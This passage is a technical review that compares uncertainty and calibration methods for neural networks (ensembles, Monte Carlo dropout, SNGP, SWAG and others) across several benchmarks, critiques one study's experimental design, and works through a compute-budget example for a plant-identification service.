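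Their time-series tests counted operations directly. The table shows results for CricketY and CricketZ, two small sets of motion-sensor recordings.

| Method | Operations (billions) | Accuracy, Y | ECE, Y | Accuracy, Z | ECE, Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 3.7 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 88.2% | 3.6% |
| Variational (16 samples) | 59.3 | 87.0% | 7.2% | 88.1% | 5.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout (10 passes) | 37.1 | 87.6% | 5.5% | 88.4% | 7.8% |
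| MIMO | 3.8 | 85.0% | 6.1% | 86.6% | 8.1% |
| BatchEnsemble | 14.8 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 87.2% | 9.2% |
| Packed-Ensemble | 3.7 | 87.0% | 9.3% | 88.6% | 10.6% |
| Deep ensemble (four) | 14.8 | 85.2% | 3.8% | 87.3% | 8.0% |

The operation counts match the number of passes almost exactly, at 16 for the variational network, ten for dropout, and four for BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble. The extra computation improved the results very little. A single network had the lowest ECE on CricketZ and the second lowest on CricketY, and no method was clearly more accurate than the others. The datasets are too small to rank the methods, and the temperatures were not tuned, but the results do show that an ensemble's advantage on large image datasets does not hold on every problem.

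When fine-tuned BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative, the ensemble raised the average AUROC for unfamiliar texts from a single network's 70.2% to 74.8% and lowered the NLL from 0.27 to 0.24. Monte Carlo dropout reached an AUROC of 72.2%, but its NLL was 0.31, worse than the single network's.

Ray and Srivastava (April 2026) report in *VOLTA* that a simple single network beats most of the ten uncertainty methods they compared it with. Their method classifies an input by its similarity to a learned prototype of each class, then applies temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, they report an ECE of 0.010 for VOLTA, 0.019 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.027 for ordinary temperature scaling.

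The experiment's design does not support the conclusion, because VOLTA used features from a residual network pretrained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, while the other methods used a small network trained from scratch on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. VOLTA also had its temperature tuned, unlike most of its competitors. None of the ten methods was a deep ensemble. The figures are also inconsistent, since both values just quoted fall outside the abstract's range of 0.044 to 0.102 for the competitors' ECEs.

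Even with its better features, VOLTA was worse than dropout at telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images (AUROC 80.2% against 84.2%). The fairest comparison is on Tiny ImageNet, where every method used the same precomputed features. VOLTA was the most accurate there, at 42.5% against 39.8% for SWAG, but a competing method had a slightly lower ECE (0.023 against 0.026). The main lesson of the study is that a good pretrained network may matter more than the uncertainty method added to it.

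Gillis and Trappenberg rate each method low, medium or high, using deep ensembles as the standard for "high". The table gives some of their ratings.

| Method | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | High | High |
| DUQ and DDU | High | Medium to high |
| SNGP | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Evidential and prior networks | Medium to high | Medium |
| Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, variational learning | Medium | Medium |
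| Last-layer Laplace | Low | Medium |
| BatchEnsemble | Low | Low |

The survey warns that the ratings combine studies with different architectures, datasets and kinds of shift, and that rankings depend on the dataset and the kind of shift. The calibration rating for DUQ and DDU seems too high, given DUQ's poor calibration on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The survey also recommends comparing methods at equal compute, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes from using several times as much training. Few of the studies above compared methods this way.

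### Familiar, shifted and unfamiliar inputs

On data similar to the training data, the methods differ less than one would expect from their published ECEs. Temperature scaling removes most of an ordinary network's overconfidence, and single-mode methods then offer little further improvement. Deep ensembles still have better accuracy and NLL, though a larger single network might match them.

The methods differ more when the inputs are damaged. A fixed temperature no longer calibrates the model well, and methods that adjust their confidence to each input do better. This was true of deep ensembles in most of the tests, SWAG on photographs from a new source, and SNGP on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. However, every method became less reliable as the damage increased, and training on distorted images sometimes helped more than any of them.

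The methods' ranking at detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on how unfamiliar the inputs are. Distance-aware networks and ensembles are good at detecting house numbers among photographs of animals and vehicles. On images that resemble the training classes, nearly all the methods perform alike. The transformer's AUROC on such images was 78.0% with one network and 78.8% with three. SNGP, an ordinary network and an ensemble were within two points of each other at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

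### A choice under a fixed budget

Suppose a company wants to identify plants in photographs that people upload. Training one network takes 100 GPU-hours. The company expects a billion photographs over the life of the model, and a GPU can classify 1,000 per second, so classifying them all once takes 278 GPU-hours. The company has a total of 800 GPU-hours available.

| Method | Training | Predictions | Total GPU-hours |
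|---|---|---|---|
| One network with temperature scaling | 100 | 278 | 378 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 101 | 278 | 379 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 120 | 278 | 398 |
| SNGP | About 100 | 444 | About 550 |
| Deep ensemble of two | 200 | 556 | 756 |
| BatchEnsemble (four) | 150 | 1,111 | 1,261 |
| Snapshot ensemble (six) | 100 | 1,667 | 1,767 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 500 | 1,389 | 1,889 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (ten passes) | 100 | 2,778 | 2,878 |
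| SWAG (30 samples) | 100 | 8,333 | 8,433 |

Prediction accounts for most of the total compute in every row, so the methods that need the least compute to train include some that need the most to use. Monte Carlo dropout would take more compute than five separate networks.

Among the methods that need less compute, the strongest candidates are an ensemble of two networks and SNGP. The ensemble would probably be more accurate, since on ImageNet adding a second network gave more than half of the NLL improvement that ten networks gave. SNGP would probably be better at flagging blurred photographs and pictures of pets or furniture. People upload plenty of both, so SNGP is the better choice here, provided it beats an ordinary temperature-scaled network on a few thousand labelled uploads.

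The service could also fit four networks into the budget by running one on every photograph and sending only the 10% it is least confident about to the other three. Training would take 400 GPU-hours and predictions 361, for a total of 761. This should help with difficult plants, but not when the first network confidently classifies a sofa as a fern.

The choice would be harder if the main worry were plant species missing from the training data, because photographs of them would look much like the familiar ones, and none of the methods in the table has shown a large advantage on such inputs. The company would probably gain more by spending some money to collect photographs of more species and using the remaining 250 GPU-hours to train on them.
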